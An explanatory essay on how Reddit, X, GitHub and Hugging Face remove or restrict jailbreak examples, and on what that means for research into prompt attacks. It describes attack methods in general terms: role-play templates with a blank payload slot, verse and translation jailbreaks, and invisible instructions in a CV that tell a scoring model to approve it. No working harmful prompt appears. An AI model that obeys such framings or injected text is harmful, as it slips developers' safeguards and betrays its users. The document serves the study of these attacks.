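# Removing jailbreak examples from the open web: effects on research into prompt attacks

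## What jailbreak examples are and where they circulate

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make an AI model give an answer that its developer trained it not to give. It may be a single sentence or several pages of role-play. A successful jailbreak produces a harmful output, such as instructions for a weapon or a ready-made phishing email. People have traded jailbreaks online since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and some of the sites that host them now delete them or restrict who may read them. People disagree about whether this makes anyone safer and how much it hinders researchers who study such attacks.

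### Why a trained model still answers

Language models learn from enormous collections of text, some of which describes how to do dangerous things, and without further training they will pass that information on. Developers therefore add another stage of training. According to a May 2026 article in The Indian Express, they show the model thousands of requests it should not answer, and from these it learns to recognise other forbidden requests. The method works only partly, and the same article reports that researchers in Italy got past the refusals of 31 AI systems by putting their requests into verse.

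The usual explanation for why jailbreaks work comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei et al., 2023), which traces them to two features of training. The first is competing objectives. Developers train the same model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, and a jailbreak words the request so that the training to follow instructions outweighs the training to refuse. The second is mismatched generalisation. A model learns language from far more text than it learns refusal from, so it can understand a request in an unusual form that its refusal training didn't cover. Wei and colleagues tested the explanation by using it to design new jailbreaks. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls it a hypothesis, though a prominent one. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds on mismatched generalisation, proposing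 that techniques a model resists one at a time may succeed in combination.

If this is right, a developer can train a model against every jailbreak seen so far and still leave it vulnerable to new ones. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it suspects no provider can currently achieve perfect resistance.

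In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, but in a prompt injection the user can be the victim. A prompt injection consists of instructions hidden in material that a model reads, such as a web page, which divert the model from its user's task. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate adds invisible text telling the model to approve the application. The model may follow this instruction because it receives a single run of text and predicts what comes next, and nothing inherent in the model separates instructions from data.

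The literature often blurs jailbreaking and prompt injection. Willison (2024), the programmer who coined "prompt injection", complained that people keep using the term when they mean jailbreaking. He counts an attack as prompt injection only if somebody has joined trusted text to untrusted text. In his running notes, Willison (2026) also criticizes the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for classifying jailbreaks as prompt injection. "Prompt attack" is the general name for both.

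### Four kinds of published material

Most jailbreaks in circulation combine a template, which is reusable text, with a payload, which is the specific forbidden request placed in it. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes a popular template that ends in a blank, where the user types a request without changing anything else. A jailbreak that works for many payloads is called universal. Piet and his co-authors believe that most jailbreaks seen in public are universal, since a prompt built for one request takes more effort and nobody else can reuse it.

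Someone who finds a jailbreak can publish several different things. Suppose a library has trained its chatbot never to reveal how a detective novel ends, and a reader discovers that it gives endings away when the request is put inside a story about a proofreader.

| Published material | In the library example | Use to someone who wants the ending | Use to a researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the method | One sentence: refusals weaken inside stories about publishing work | An idea; the person must still write a prompt, which may fail | A category to investigate, with nothing to run |
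| Template | The proofreader story, word for word, with a blank for the title | Potentially the ending of every novel, until the library retrains the chatbot | A text to run on other chatbots with any set of titles, or to train a detector on |
| Complete prompt | The same story with one title filled in | One ending at once, and the rest for the trouble of changing the title | A close repeat of the reported test |
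| Harmful output | The chatbot's reply, naming the murderer | The ending itself, with no chatbot needed | A check that the reply was correct |

Deleting the payload from a complete prompt leaves the template, so publishing a complete prompt is nearly the same as publishing its template. The danger of the harmful output depends only on the payload, and ranges from a nuisance, such as a spoiler for a novel, to a serious threat, such as a working recipe for a pathogen. A template can become less effective once the developer trains the model against it, but fixing the model doesn't undo the release of earlier outputs.

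The more a jailbreak depends on exact wording, the less a description alone helps someone reproduce it. Willison reports an experiment by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell on prompts that imitate the style of a model's internal reasoning. When they rewrote the text in a slightly different style with the same meaning, the attacks' average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. On this evidence, someone who wants to misuse a model may well fail if they have only the description. A researcher may fail for the same reason, and would then conclude that a vulnerable model was safe.

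People can also disagree about whether a text is a jailbreak, so a website that bans jailbreaks has to judge each post. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. As Anthropic understood it, the reason was a method that essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to fix the flaws in a piece of software. The company called this a potential narrow jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a little information in specific circumstances. But Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the government's report, thought the model was working as intended, according to an account quoted by Willison.

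### Where examples circulate and who uses them

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 1,405 jailbreaks from 14 sources, which give a fair picture of where early jailbreaks circulated. The sources include three Reddit forums, among them r/ChatGPTJailbreak, which Reddit has since banned, and six servers on Discord, a chat service whose servers people join by invitation. They also include prompt-sharing sites such as FlowGPT, where users tag what they upload, and JailbreakChat, which ran from early 2023 to 2024. According to Piet and colleagues, anyone could submit a template to JailbreakChat, and after a brief vetting logged-in users voted it up or down.

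Researchers also share jailbreak examples. Shen and colleagues and Piet and colleagues both put their collections on the code host GitHub, and dataset hubs such as Hugging Face host collections too. Papers often print examples in full, and people repost them on blogs and social media. In July 2023 Willison took an attack string from a newly published paper, tried it on ChatGPT, found it worked and posted it.

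Much of the material academics use to test detectors began as hobbyists' forum posts, so the loss of a forum can affect their research. Piet and his co-authors, for example, built their dataset from archived copies of JailbreakChat and the jailbreaks that Shen's team had collected, then added ordinary conversations from a third source.

Shen and colleagues judge that the people who post jailbreaks are mostly amateurs, though they also note that jailbreaks turn up in underground services that criminals run on top of public models. Security firms look for jailbreaks professionally. The Indian Express reports that the firm LayerX found one in Claude and told Anthropic, and that researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania spent less than $50 drawing harmful answers from six models. Developers also use jailbreaks. According to a 2023 press account that Willison quotes, OpenAI has added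 successful attacks to ChatGPT's training data in the hope that the model learns to ignore them. Anthropic had governments, outside firms and its own staff attack Fable 5 for thousands of hours before release. Not all jailbreaks are public, because some people who find a new one keep it to themselves so that no company will fix it.

### How a study of prompt attacks works

Researchers begin by assembling payloads. Shen and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to draft 30 questions for each of 13 subjects that the company's usage policy ruled out, and checked the questions by hand. Researchers then copy templates from the places above, take them from earlier papers or generate them with software. The templates need a good deal of cleaning. Piet and colleagues, for example, removed duplicates, corrected labels and supplied payloads where a post lacked one.

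The researchers then put each payload into each template, send the resulting prompts to a model, and save the replies along with the model's version and settings. Shen's team ran 55 jailbreaks with 390 questions, five times each, for a total of 107,250 samples. They also sent the questions without jailbreaks as a control, since a question that the model answers anyway doesn't test a jailbreak. Finally, researchers identify the harmful outputs using a judge, which may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or a second model.

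A safety classifier is a separate model that screens prompts or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. To build one, researchers typically need jailbreaks to train it on and harmless prompts to make sure it doesn't block them. The dataset in Piet and colleagues' study of a jailbreak defence contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts.

If a template has been deleted, anyone repeating an old study has to substitute another text and can no longer tell whether a changed result comes from the model or from the substitute. Missing payloads do less obvious damage, because without the text of the requests nobody can check whether answering them would breach a developer's policy. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a large comparison of jailbreaks whose creators had published their 160 forbidden requests. The comparison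 had reported success rates above 80% on two OpenAI models for requests about political activities. Chouldechova's team read the ten requests in that category and found that answering would clearly breach OpenAI's policy in one case, arguably in seven and not at all in two.

Studies report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce a harmful output, as judged by a stated method. Suppose the library tries the proofreader template on 50 novels, and the chatbot names the right murderer for 20, names the wrong one for 5 and refuses the other 25. A judge who knows the books counts 20 successes, a rate of 40%. A judge that only searches for words of refusal also counts the 5 wrong answers, which raises the rate to 50%. If the chatbot gives away 15 of the 20 correct endings when simply asked, only five of the successes are due to the template.

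Real judges can differ by far more than ten points. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight attacks on three small open models with the same 50 requests. For attacks that translate the request into a little-used language, a search for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 96.0%, while a model used to judge whether the reply was specific and convincing gave 2.7%. The saved replies help explain the gap. In 31 of the 50 that the team read, the model had only translated the request back into English. Nguyen and colleagues note that disagreement alone does not show which judge is wrong, and that finding out takes independent labels for individual replies. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) uses such labels, from human readers, to compare six widely used judges, each with its own definition of success.

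The number of tries also affects the reported success rate. Many studies count a request as a success if any one of several tries works, so "an attempt" may cover dozens of replies. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. For *p* = 1%, the chance is 1% after one try and about 60% after 90. Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain requests, with no jailbreak, 50 times each to an older Meta model at a setting that makes its replies vary widely, and got a success rate of 83%. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the comparison they were re-examining had scored 88% on that model. The two figures come from different judges, so they are not strictly comparable, but they raise some doubt about how much the jailbreak contributed.

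People take three positions on what to do with jailbreak examples. Supporters of restriction want hosts to remove working examples, or at least make them hard to find. Supporters of open publication want anyone to be able to read and test them. Supporters of controlled release would give vetted researchers access, or publish examples after the developer has had time to respond. The three groups disagree about whether removal prevents misuse, given that jailbreaks are easy to copy and people keep inventing new ones; whether defences need public examples or only ones that developers hold; and what independent researchers lose when examples are removed.

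## How platforms remove or restrict jailbreak material

A platform can remove a jailbreak by deleting the post, closing the community where it appeared or suspending the author's account. It can also leave the text up but limit its audience by requiring readers to log in or request access. Reddit, X, GitHub and Hugging Face use different combinations of these measures. Of the four, only X mentions jailbreaking in its rules, in a clause of its terms that seems to cover attacks on X's own systems and not posts about other companies' models. Moderators on the other three usually have to remove a jailbreak under a different rule, such as one against interference with the site, malware or illegal content.

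### Reddit

Reddit closed r/ChatGPTJailbreak on 18 December 2025. According to the technology news site PiunikaWeb, the forum had over 229,000 users, and visitors now see only a notice that the community violated Rule 8. PiunikaWeb describes this as the rule against "interfering with the normal use of Reddit". One person complained on X that Reddit had given the community no warning. Reddit does not appear to have publicly explained the decision.

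It isn't clear how the forum broke this rule. A rule about interference most naturally covers spam, or attacks that stop the site from working, whereas a ChatGPT jailbreak targets another company's product. Reddit may have found posts that disrupted its own systems, or it may read the rule broadly enough to cover jailbreaks in general. When a notice gives only a rule number, people who run other AI forums on Reddit can't tell which explanation is right, and so which posts they should delete.

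Users have guessed at Reddit's reasons. Some think that jailbreaks threatened its deals to supply data to companies such as OpenAI. A blog post, RoboRhythms' *r/ChatGPTJailbreak Banned After Rule 8 Enforcement*, calls the ban a power move meant to discourage resistance. Neither theory comes with evidence. The same post cites Reddit's 2024 transparency report, in which the great majority of actions against whole communities were based on Reddit's own content policy, not government requests. If that is accurate, Reddit most likely acted on its own initiative, but its reasons remain unknown.

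Reddit has explained other bans more fully. In February 2025 it closed r/WhitePeopleTwitter, a forum for funny posts from X, after Elon Musk complained. According to Engadget's *Reddit temporarily bans r/WhitePeopleTwitter*, Reddit cited "a prevalence of violent content" in its notice and said the forum would reopen in 72 hours. It also promised to support the forum's moderators in the meantime. The members of r/ChatGPTJailbreak got no reopening date and, as far as anyone has reported, no explanation of which posts were at fault.

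Closing a community is also a crude way to remove jailbreaks, because it hides every post, including descriptions of methods and arguments about whether a prompt works, as well as the templates. Volunteer moderators can be more selective by deleting individual posts. IBTimes UK's *Reddit Unveils AI-Powered Moderation Tools To Help Enforce Rules* (2026) describes Rules Hub, a new Reddit tool in which moderators write a rule in ordinary prose and a language model checks whether a post breaks it. A forum could use this to allow discussion of jailbreaks and ban working prompts. The model would then have to classify posts as jailbreaks or not, and experts couldn't agree on what counted as one in the case of Fable 5.

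Reddit is also making copies of its pages harder to get. IBTimes UK reports that the company has blocked public archive services, now requires a login for the older version of its site and plans to narrow access to its API, the interface through which outside programs read posts. Reddit says it wants to stop firms from collecting its data without permission. But the measures also make it harder for researchers to find out what a banned forum contained, since they can no longer count on an archive having saved it.

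### X

X's terms of service that took effect on 15 January 2026 count "attempts to bypass platform controls" as misuse, and list jailbreaking, prompt engineering and prompt injection as ways of making such an attempt. The list of misuses in X's 2024 terms had no equivalent. CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone* quotes the new clause, and PiunikaWeb credits a well-known jailbreaker who posts as Pliny the Liberator with noticing it.

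The words "platform controls" limit what the clause covers. Grok, the chatbot made by X's parent company xAI, runs inside X, so jailbreaking Grok there bypasses a platform control, but posting a template written for ChatGPT does not. CryptoSlate also takes the clause to be about people who try to defeat the safeguards on AI features. X's own summary, *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), supports this interpretation, as it mentions only "additional prohibitions against interfering with the services" and doesn't use the word "jailbreaking". On this reading, X has banned attempts to bypass controls on its own systems but has not banned posting jailbreak prompts.

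It is harder to tell how X's rules apply to posts containing Grok jailbreaks. Anyone who posts a working one has probably tried it, so the post could be evidence of misuse. It is less clear whether posting it is itself an attempt to bypass X's controls, particularly if the poster found the prompt elsewhere and never ran it. The mention of prompt engineering adds to the uncertainty, because people also use that phrase for wording a request carefully to get a better answer. X almost certainly does not mean to ban that, so the phrase makes sense only when read together with the words about bypassing controls.

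X can act against someone who posts jailbreaks without relying on this clause. Its updated terms make users responsible for the prompts they enter and the outputs they obtain, as well as for what they post. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in platforms' terms, X may also suspend or terminate accounts for reasons that include "risk of legal exposure". Users outside Europe who want to sue X must do so in one of two named Texas counties, which will put off most people who have lost an account over a single post.

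Whether a reader can see a post can also depend on their country. X says that in places such as the EU and the UK, it may have to remove material that local law treats as harmful or unsafe, even if the material is legal. It then blocks the material only in the country concerned, so a harmful output that X hides from British readers may stay visible elsewhere.

Most of the recent pressure on X has concerned outputs rather than prompts. Open Terms Archive's *X focuses its automated enforcement on child protection in the UK* reports that the company added the phrase "content harmful to children" to its British rules in seven places in January 2026. From December 2025, the press and regulators had reported that people were using Grok's image tools to make sexually suggestive pictures of young women and girls and sharing them on X. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, opened an investigation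 on 12 January. Grok already had a "spicy" mode that lifted its restrictions on adult content, so some of these images may not have required a jailbreak.

### GitHub

GitHub is the most permissive of the four platforms towards attack research. Its rule on malware and exploits allows dual-use content, which helps both attackers and defenders. GitHub says publishing this content has educational value and benefits security researchers overall, and it assumes that people who post it mean well. The company adopted this approach after a dispute in 2021 over its removal of a working exploit.

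GitHub forbids people to use its platform in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, which it defines as overuse of resources, physical damage, downtime, denial of service or loss of data. Most jailbreaks cause none of these. If a role-play template gets a chatbot to write a racist pamphlet, the result may be vile, but it isn't technical harm. Prompt injections fit the definition better. If an attacker hides instructions in a GitHub repository that cause coding assistants reading it to delete their users' work, GitHub could reasonably treat that repository as part of an attack.

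Even then, GitHub removes material only as a last resort. In what it calls rare cases of very widespread abuse, it usually puts the material behind a login. Anyone with an account can still read it, but the attacker can no longer deliver it to victims who aren't logged in. GitHub tries to contact the project's owners, lifts restrictions when it can and hears appeals. It also says it does not aim to permanently remove particular dual-use content, or copies of it, from the platform.

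GitHub gives less protection to gists, which are snippets shared outside any repository, than to repositories. It cannot put a gist behind a login, so it may delete the entire gist instead. Many jailbreaks are short enough to post as gists. GitHub also does not extend its tolerance for research to npm, its library of software packages, which it regards as a place for installing and running code. An ordinary repository is therefore the safest place on GitHub for a researcher to publish a jailbreak collection. GitHub recommends, but does not require, that owners label dangerous material clearly and name a contact for complaints, so that they can resolve problems before anyone reports them to the company.

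GitHub's second rule is much stricter and covers fewer subjects. It bans projects that are designed for, promote or suggest using language models or other AI tools to make sexual material involving minors, violent extremist propaganda, or sexually explicit media of people without their consent. Moderators look at a project's setup, marketing and documentation, the sites it links to, and the help its maintainers give users.

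GitHub can therefore treat the same template differently depending on how a project presents it. A general-purpose template in a repository about testing detectors is dual-use content, but the same text could break the stricter rule if the project's documentation recommends it for making sexual images of classmates. This is probably the only workable approach for universal jailbreaks, because moderators can't tell from the template alone what anyone will use it for. However, they have to judge a project's purpose from its presentation, and a malicious project can copy the language of a research project.

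PiunikaWeb's report on the Reddit ban also claims that GitHub was "pulling repositories" and that the major platforms appeared to be coordinating. But it names no repository and quotes no notice from GitHub, so the claim remains unconfirmed. The evidence for coordination is equally weak. X announced its new terms two days before Reddit closed the forum, but the two companies relied on different rules, and X's rule probably wouldn't have covered most of what the forum's members posted.

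### Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts datasets and AI models, improvised its early decisions about dangerous material. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan, a language model he had trained on posts from the forum 4chan. Hugging Face had no content policy for such a case. Three days later its chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote that he did not support the experiment. He suggested the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings about its limitations and switched off the features that let people without technical skills try it in a browser or deploy it with one click.

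Hugging Face now has a written policy. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* quotes clauses covering content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and content that attempts "to transmit or generate malicious code". The second clause could matter to jailbreak researchers because, read literally, it covers a dataset that includes requests for malware. Hugging Face evidently doesn't apply it so strictly, since the site hosts jailbreak collections, but the wording would allow it to.

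Other clauses concern harm to people. ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* lists sexual content involving minors, sexual content made or shared without the subject's consent, private information about others and infringements of intellectual property. Before uploading, users must also take steps to reduce the risk that their material could help someone generate child sexual exploitation material or "pro-terror material". ConductAtlas' summary presents this as a duty on all users, but ConductAtlas elsewhere labels it a rule for Australian users, so it may not apply to everyone. Where it does apply, it could affect a researcher who publishes a universal jailbreak for an image model, even in a dataset without images.

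Hugging Face may also moderate kinds of content that aren't on the list as the technology changes. ConductAtlas sees this as a way to respond to risks the company didn't foresee. Hugging Face could therefore restrict jailbreak datasets without first writing a rule about them.

To report a repository on Hugging Face, a user picks a reason, such as an ethical or legal issue, and describes the problem. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that this opens a public discussion, where the uploader can see the complaint and reply to it. Users of r/ChatGPTJailbreak seem not to have had that opportunity. However, a public complaint about a dangerous file also shows other people where to find it.

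If Hugging Face decides against the uploader, it can remove the content, disable access to it, or suspend or close the account. Users can complain by email. ConductAtlas notes that the policy sets no fixed notice period or deadline for resolving complaints. Users in the EU have more protection because the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, entitles them to a statement of reasons and lets them take the dispute to a certified body outside the courts.

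Hugging Face also lets uploaders restrict their own datasets through gating. Hugging Face's *Gated datasets* explains that the owner turns on access requests in the dataset's settings, writes the conditions and can add questions, for example about the applicant's employer or country. Anyone who wants the files must then share their contact details and accept the conditions. Outsiders can still see that the dataset exists and read its description, but they can't list, preview or download the files. If a dataset is private instead, outsiders who try its address get an error message and can't apply for access.

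By default, Hugging Face approves every access request automatically, so a stranger only has to fill in a form, and nobody checks whether the answers are true. The owner can choose to review each request manually instead. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* adds that owners can withdraw access at any time and that rejected applicants cannot apply again. Withdrawing access stops further downloads but does not affect copies people already have.

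The protection a gate gives therefore depends on its owner. Suppose the reader who found the proofreader jailbreak in the library example gates a dataset of similar templates. With automatic approval, anyone can get the templates within a minute, though the reader gets a list of names and email addresses, some of which may be fake. With manual review, the reader could limit access to people at known universities, but this takes time and requires a way to tell real academics from impostors.

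### Legal duties to remove harmful outputs

Platforms can largely decide whether to host a jailbreak template, but the law requires them to report or remove some harmful content, whether a person or a model made it. The main duties cover child abuse material, terrorist content and intimate images, so they do not apply to a typical text output such as a phishing email.

US federal law makes it a crime to possess or distribute child sexual abuse material, including images altered to show an identifiable child. An online provider that learns of apparent material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, but does not have to search for it. The law has no general exemption for research, so a researcher who gets an image model to produce such a picture can't lawfully keep it as proof that the jailbreak worked, and may commit an offence by running the test at all. In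 November 2025 the UK government proposed letting approved AI developers and child-protection organisations test whether models can make such images.

An EU regulation that has applied since June 2022 lets national authorities order hosts to remove terrorist content, including text, within an hour. Its definition of such content includes instructions for making explosives or other weapons for the purpose of committing a terrorist offence, so it could cover the output of a successful jailbreak. The regulation exempts material published for education, journalism, art or research, or to counter terrorism. A paper that prints part of such an output to document a flaw therefore has a defence that an anonymous post with the same words might lack. Hosts must give people whose content they remove a way to complain.

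The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, covers intimate images published without the subject's consent, including realistic ones made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The criminal part of the Act exempts disclosures made in good faith for a legitimate scientific or educational purpose. The part on removal has no such exemption and gives the person who posted the image no right of appeal, so a researcher might avoid prosecution but still have the material removed.

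A template on its own contains none of this material, so these duties will rarely apply to it. They apply more readily to the outputs that researchers save. A research team that publishes its templates and withholds its most dangerous outputs avoids most of the legal risk, but other researchers then have fewer outputs to check its results against.

### Copyright notices and over-removal

Copyright law gives companies another way to get material removed, and it has led to removals on a far larger scale than the ban of one forum. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) sets out how copyright holders complain to a host and what the host must then do. The Act is of little use against an ordinary jailbreak, because any copyright in the prompt would normally belong to whoever wrote it, not the company whose model it attacks. But a company could use the Act against a repository that combined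 jailbreaks with the company's leaked code or internal documents.

A single takedown notice can affect thousands of repositories. On 31 March 2026, a software engineer found that Anthropic had accidentally released the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. The leak contained about 1,900 files and 512,000 lines of code, according to Business Standard's *Claude Code leak* (2026), a Bloomberg report. People copied the code to GitHub, and Anthropic sent a takedown notice. GitHub then disabled more than 8,100 repositories, according to PiunikaWeb (2026).

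Most of the repositories that GitHub disabled turned out to be the wrong ones. Anthropic soon withdrew most of its request and limited it to one repository and 96 forks, according to a French article, *Anthropic affirme que son avis DMCA visant à lutter contre la diffusion*. These made up about 1.2% of the disabled repositories. A fork is a copy of a repository that stays linked to the original, and all the linked copies form a network. The repository in Anthropic's notice belonged to the same network as the company's own public Claude Code repository, which thousands of developers had forked legitimately.

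One of the affected developers, known as Theo, had no leaked code in his fork, only a proposed edit to a skill (a small add-on for the assistant). Gergely Orosz, who writes a technology newsletter, called the notice an abuse of the DMCA. Anthropic blamed a communication error, and GitHub restored the repositories. While thousands of harmless projects were offline, copies of the leaked code remained easy to find on GitHub and on Codeberg, a German host outside the direct reach of the DMCA.

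GitHub had tried to prevent this sort of mistake. In *A Better DMCA Process* (2014), it promised to give users a chance, where possible, to fix problems before it took content down. It also promised not to disable forks automatically when it acted against the parent repository, unless the notice explicitly included them. This protects forks from complaints about the parent alone, but it relies on the sender to identify which forks to include, and the sender may not know what they contain.

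Van der Sar's *Takedown Notice Hits 102,000 Wand-Enhancer Repositories on GitHub* describes a larger case than Anthropic's. The notice concerned four files in a program that unlocks paid features of a video-game tool. GitHub applied it to the project's entire fork network, which affected more than 100,000 repositories. The original project stayed online without the four files.

Both cases concern ordinary software, but jailbreak collections on GitHub also have forks. If a collection contained a file that a company owned, a takedown notice covering the whole fork network could disable research copies that never included the file. The owners of those copies could contest the notice, though not always quickly. On Hugging Face, for example, a user can send a counter-notification, and the company that complained then has 14 US business days to take legal action.

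| Host | Rule | What it restricts | Route of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Rule 8, on interfering with normal use of the site | The whole r/ChatGPTJailbreak community | None reported in this case |
| X | Misuse clause in the January 2026 terms | Attempts to bypass X's own controls; probably not posts about other models | For users outside Europe, legal claims go to courts in Texas |
| GitHub | Malware and exploits | Material that directly supports an unlawful attack; dual-use research may stay | GitHub's appeals process |
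| GitHub | Synthetic media and AI tools | Projects that promote AI-made child abuse material, extremist propaganda or non-consensual sexual images | GitHub's appeals process |
| GitHub | DMCA policy | Repositories named in a copyright notice, sometimes with their whole fork network | Counter-notice |
| Hugging Face | Content policy | Illegal content, malicious code and listed harms, with room to add others | Complaint by email; for EU users, also an outside dispute body |
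| Hugging Face | Gating by the dataset's owner | Files in a dataset whose existence stays public | None against the owner; a rejected user cannot reapply |

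## The case for restricting circulation

Hosts that remove jailbreaks often do so under rules written for other purposes, so the fullest arguments for restriction come from others, including AI developers, biosecurity researchers and people who test models' safeguards. They make four independent arguments, which do not all justify removing the same material.

### Templates let people copy skill they lack

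Writing a jailbreak for a well-defended model takes skill, or at least patience, while using someone else's template takes very little of either. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's tests of leading developers' safeguards, Xander Davies compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe that consistently yields harmful and accurate information. Anthropic said in 2025 that it worries most about universal jailbreaks that extract detailed, accurate answers to most questions in a subject.

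*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply a piece of knowledge but not to discover it. Experts would have worked it out anyway, and the least capable can't use it even when they have it. Ready-made code for exploiting a software flaw extends the zone to amateurs, whom security professionals call "script kiddies". A jailbreak template works like such code, while a description of a jailbreak method is more like a scientific insight, which mainly helps people who could almost have found it themselves.

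Two proposed severity scales rate a jailbreak as more serious once it is public. Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, for jailbreaks that unlock help with hacking, has four components, including how easily an attacker can obtain the jailbreak. On that component, a public jailbreak gets the full score, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes a similar measure that ranks an openly published prompt above an openly published technique.

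Removal can prevent misuse in this way only if some people want to misuse a model, can't jailbreak it themselves, and would give up or lose time without a template. Such people seem to exist. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* describes interviews with former members of a Boko Haram faction in West Africa. They said foreign operatives ran training sessions between 2023 and 2025 to show commanders how to prompt and jailbreak AI models. Between 30 and 50 leaders and selected fighters attended one session. According to ASIS International, the operatives also supplied encrypted laptops, paid subscriptions, and advice on getting past platforms' restrictions.

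These fighters needed someone else's skill, but they got it from private trainers. Removing public posts would have made little difference unless the trainers had learned from such posts. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, also criticizes public discussion for focusing too much on technical jailbreaks. A jailbreak template adds little if an ordinary conversation is enough to get a dangerous answer.

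A jailbreak template also makes up only for a lack of skill with language models. Anthropic's scale counts hacking expertise separately, and a jailbreak scores lower if its user needs that expertise to tell which outputs work. Someone who uses a template to ask about pathogens likewise has to know enough about them to recognise a wrong answer.

The skill-transfer argument is a good reason to remove universal templates. It is also a good reason to remove complete prompts, since anyone can delete the payload and keep the template. It is a much weaker reason to remove descriptions, because a reader who has only the idea must still find wording that works. It is no reason to remove harmful outputs, which don't teach anyone to jailbreak.

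### Some outputs do damage by themselves

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He distinguishes several ways this can happen, three of which apply to jailbreaks:

- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A harmful output can be one, if it is accurate.
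- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all that a well-prepared person needs. A description of a jailbreak method can be one.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing out which known ideas are most potent, and so saving an adversary a long search. JailbreakChat's votes may have done this by showing visitors which templates other users rated highly.

The case for withholding outputs is strongest for data hazards, because fixing the model doesn't take the details back from people who have saved them. Biosecurity researchers make a similar argument about scientific data. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed a framework for handling certain biological data as carefully as sensitive health records. They worry that infectious-disease datasets could enable AI to design deadly viruses, and Axios notes that nobody can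 recall such data once it reaches the open web. Nobody can recall a model's output from the open web either, though the researchers were not writing about jailbreaks.

Other outputs harm the person they depict. An AI-made intimate image needs no further step by an attacker to do damage, though it falls outside Bostrom's definition because it is not true information. Microsoft's *Strengthening our approach to tackling non-consensual intimate imagery* says the harm to the individual is the same whether an image is real or synthetic. Claims Journal (2025) quotes Steven Masada, a lawyer in Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, on the "serious and lasting impacts of abusive imagery for victims".

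Microsoft followed this reasoning in a lawsuit it filed in December 2024 over a network that resold altered access to AI services, along with instructions for making intimate images of celebrities. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) explains that the company left the images and prompts out of its court filings to prevent harmful content from circulating further. Withholding the images prevents further harm to the people in them, while a prompt can help someone make more images. A prompt that names its victim may also be hurtful in itself.

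When an output gives information, the argument for removing it depends on whether the information is accurate and not easily found elsewhere. A garbled recipe, or one that any textbook contains, adds little danger. Someone therefore has to assess the output before deciding to remove it, and that person may need to be an expert. The harm of an intimate image is plain without such an assessment.

These arguments don't justify removing a jailbreak template that leaves the harmful request blank, or a description of how the template works. Researchers can redact the dangerous parts of an output and leave enough to show that the model answered, though readers must then trust them about what they removed.

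Bostrom aims only to catalogue the harms of information, without weighing them against its benefits, so his paper doesn't settle what anyone should remove. He also warns that clumsy suppression can backfire, because an adversary may infer that a hidden idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a memoir he calls rather dull, which became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it.

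### Publication may help attackers for longer than defenders

Software maintainers can often fix a flaw completely within weeks of its publication. But if a model's weakness has no complete fix, attackers may go on using the publication long after defenders have learned what they can from it. Shevlane and Dafoe list the factors that determine whether a publication gives more help to people who want to misuse a technology or to those trying to stop them.

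| Factor | Question | In the case of a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Possession without publication | Would attackers have found the knowledge themselves or got it from each other? Would defenders have had it anyway? | Some attackers can write their own or trade them privately; developers employ testers who may already know the method |
| Ability to use it | Will each side notice and understand the publication, and does it contain everything they need? Can defensive knowledge help attackers, or the reverse? | A template needs little understanding; a description needs more |
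| People working on a solution | How many more people will look for a fix? | Outsiders can suggest defences, but only the developer can retrain a closed model |
| Availability of a solution | Is the weakness fundamental? Can defenders detect the attack? Would it overwhelm any defence? | Blocking one template is easier than removing the weakness behind it |
| Cost of spreading the solution | Can one organisation impose the fix, or must many people act? | A company can update its own chatbot, but not copies of an open model that people have downloaded |

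Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. By that standard, a person who reposts a jailbreak template can't justify it just by saying that others might do the same.

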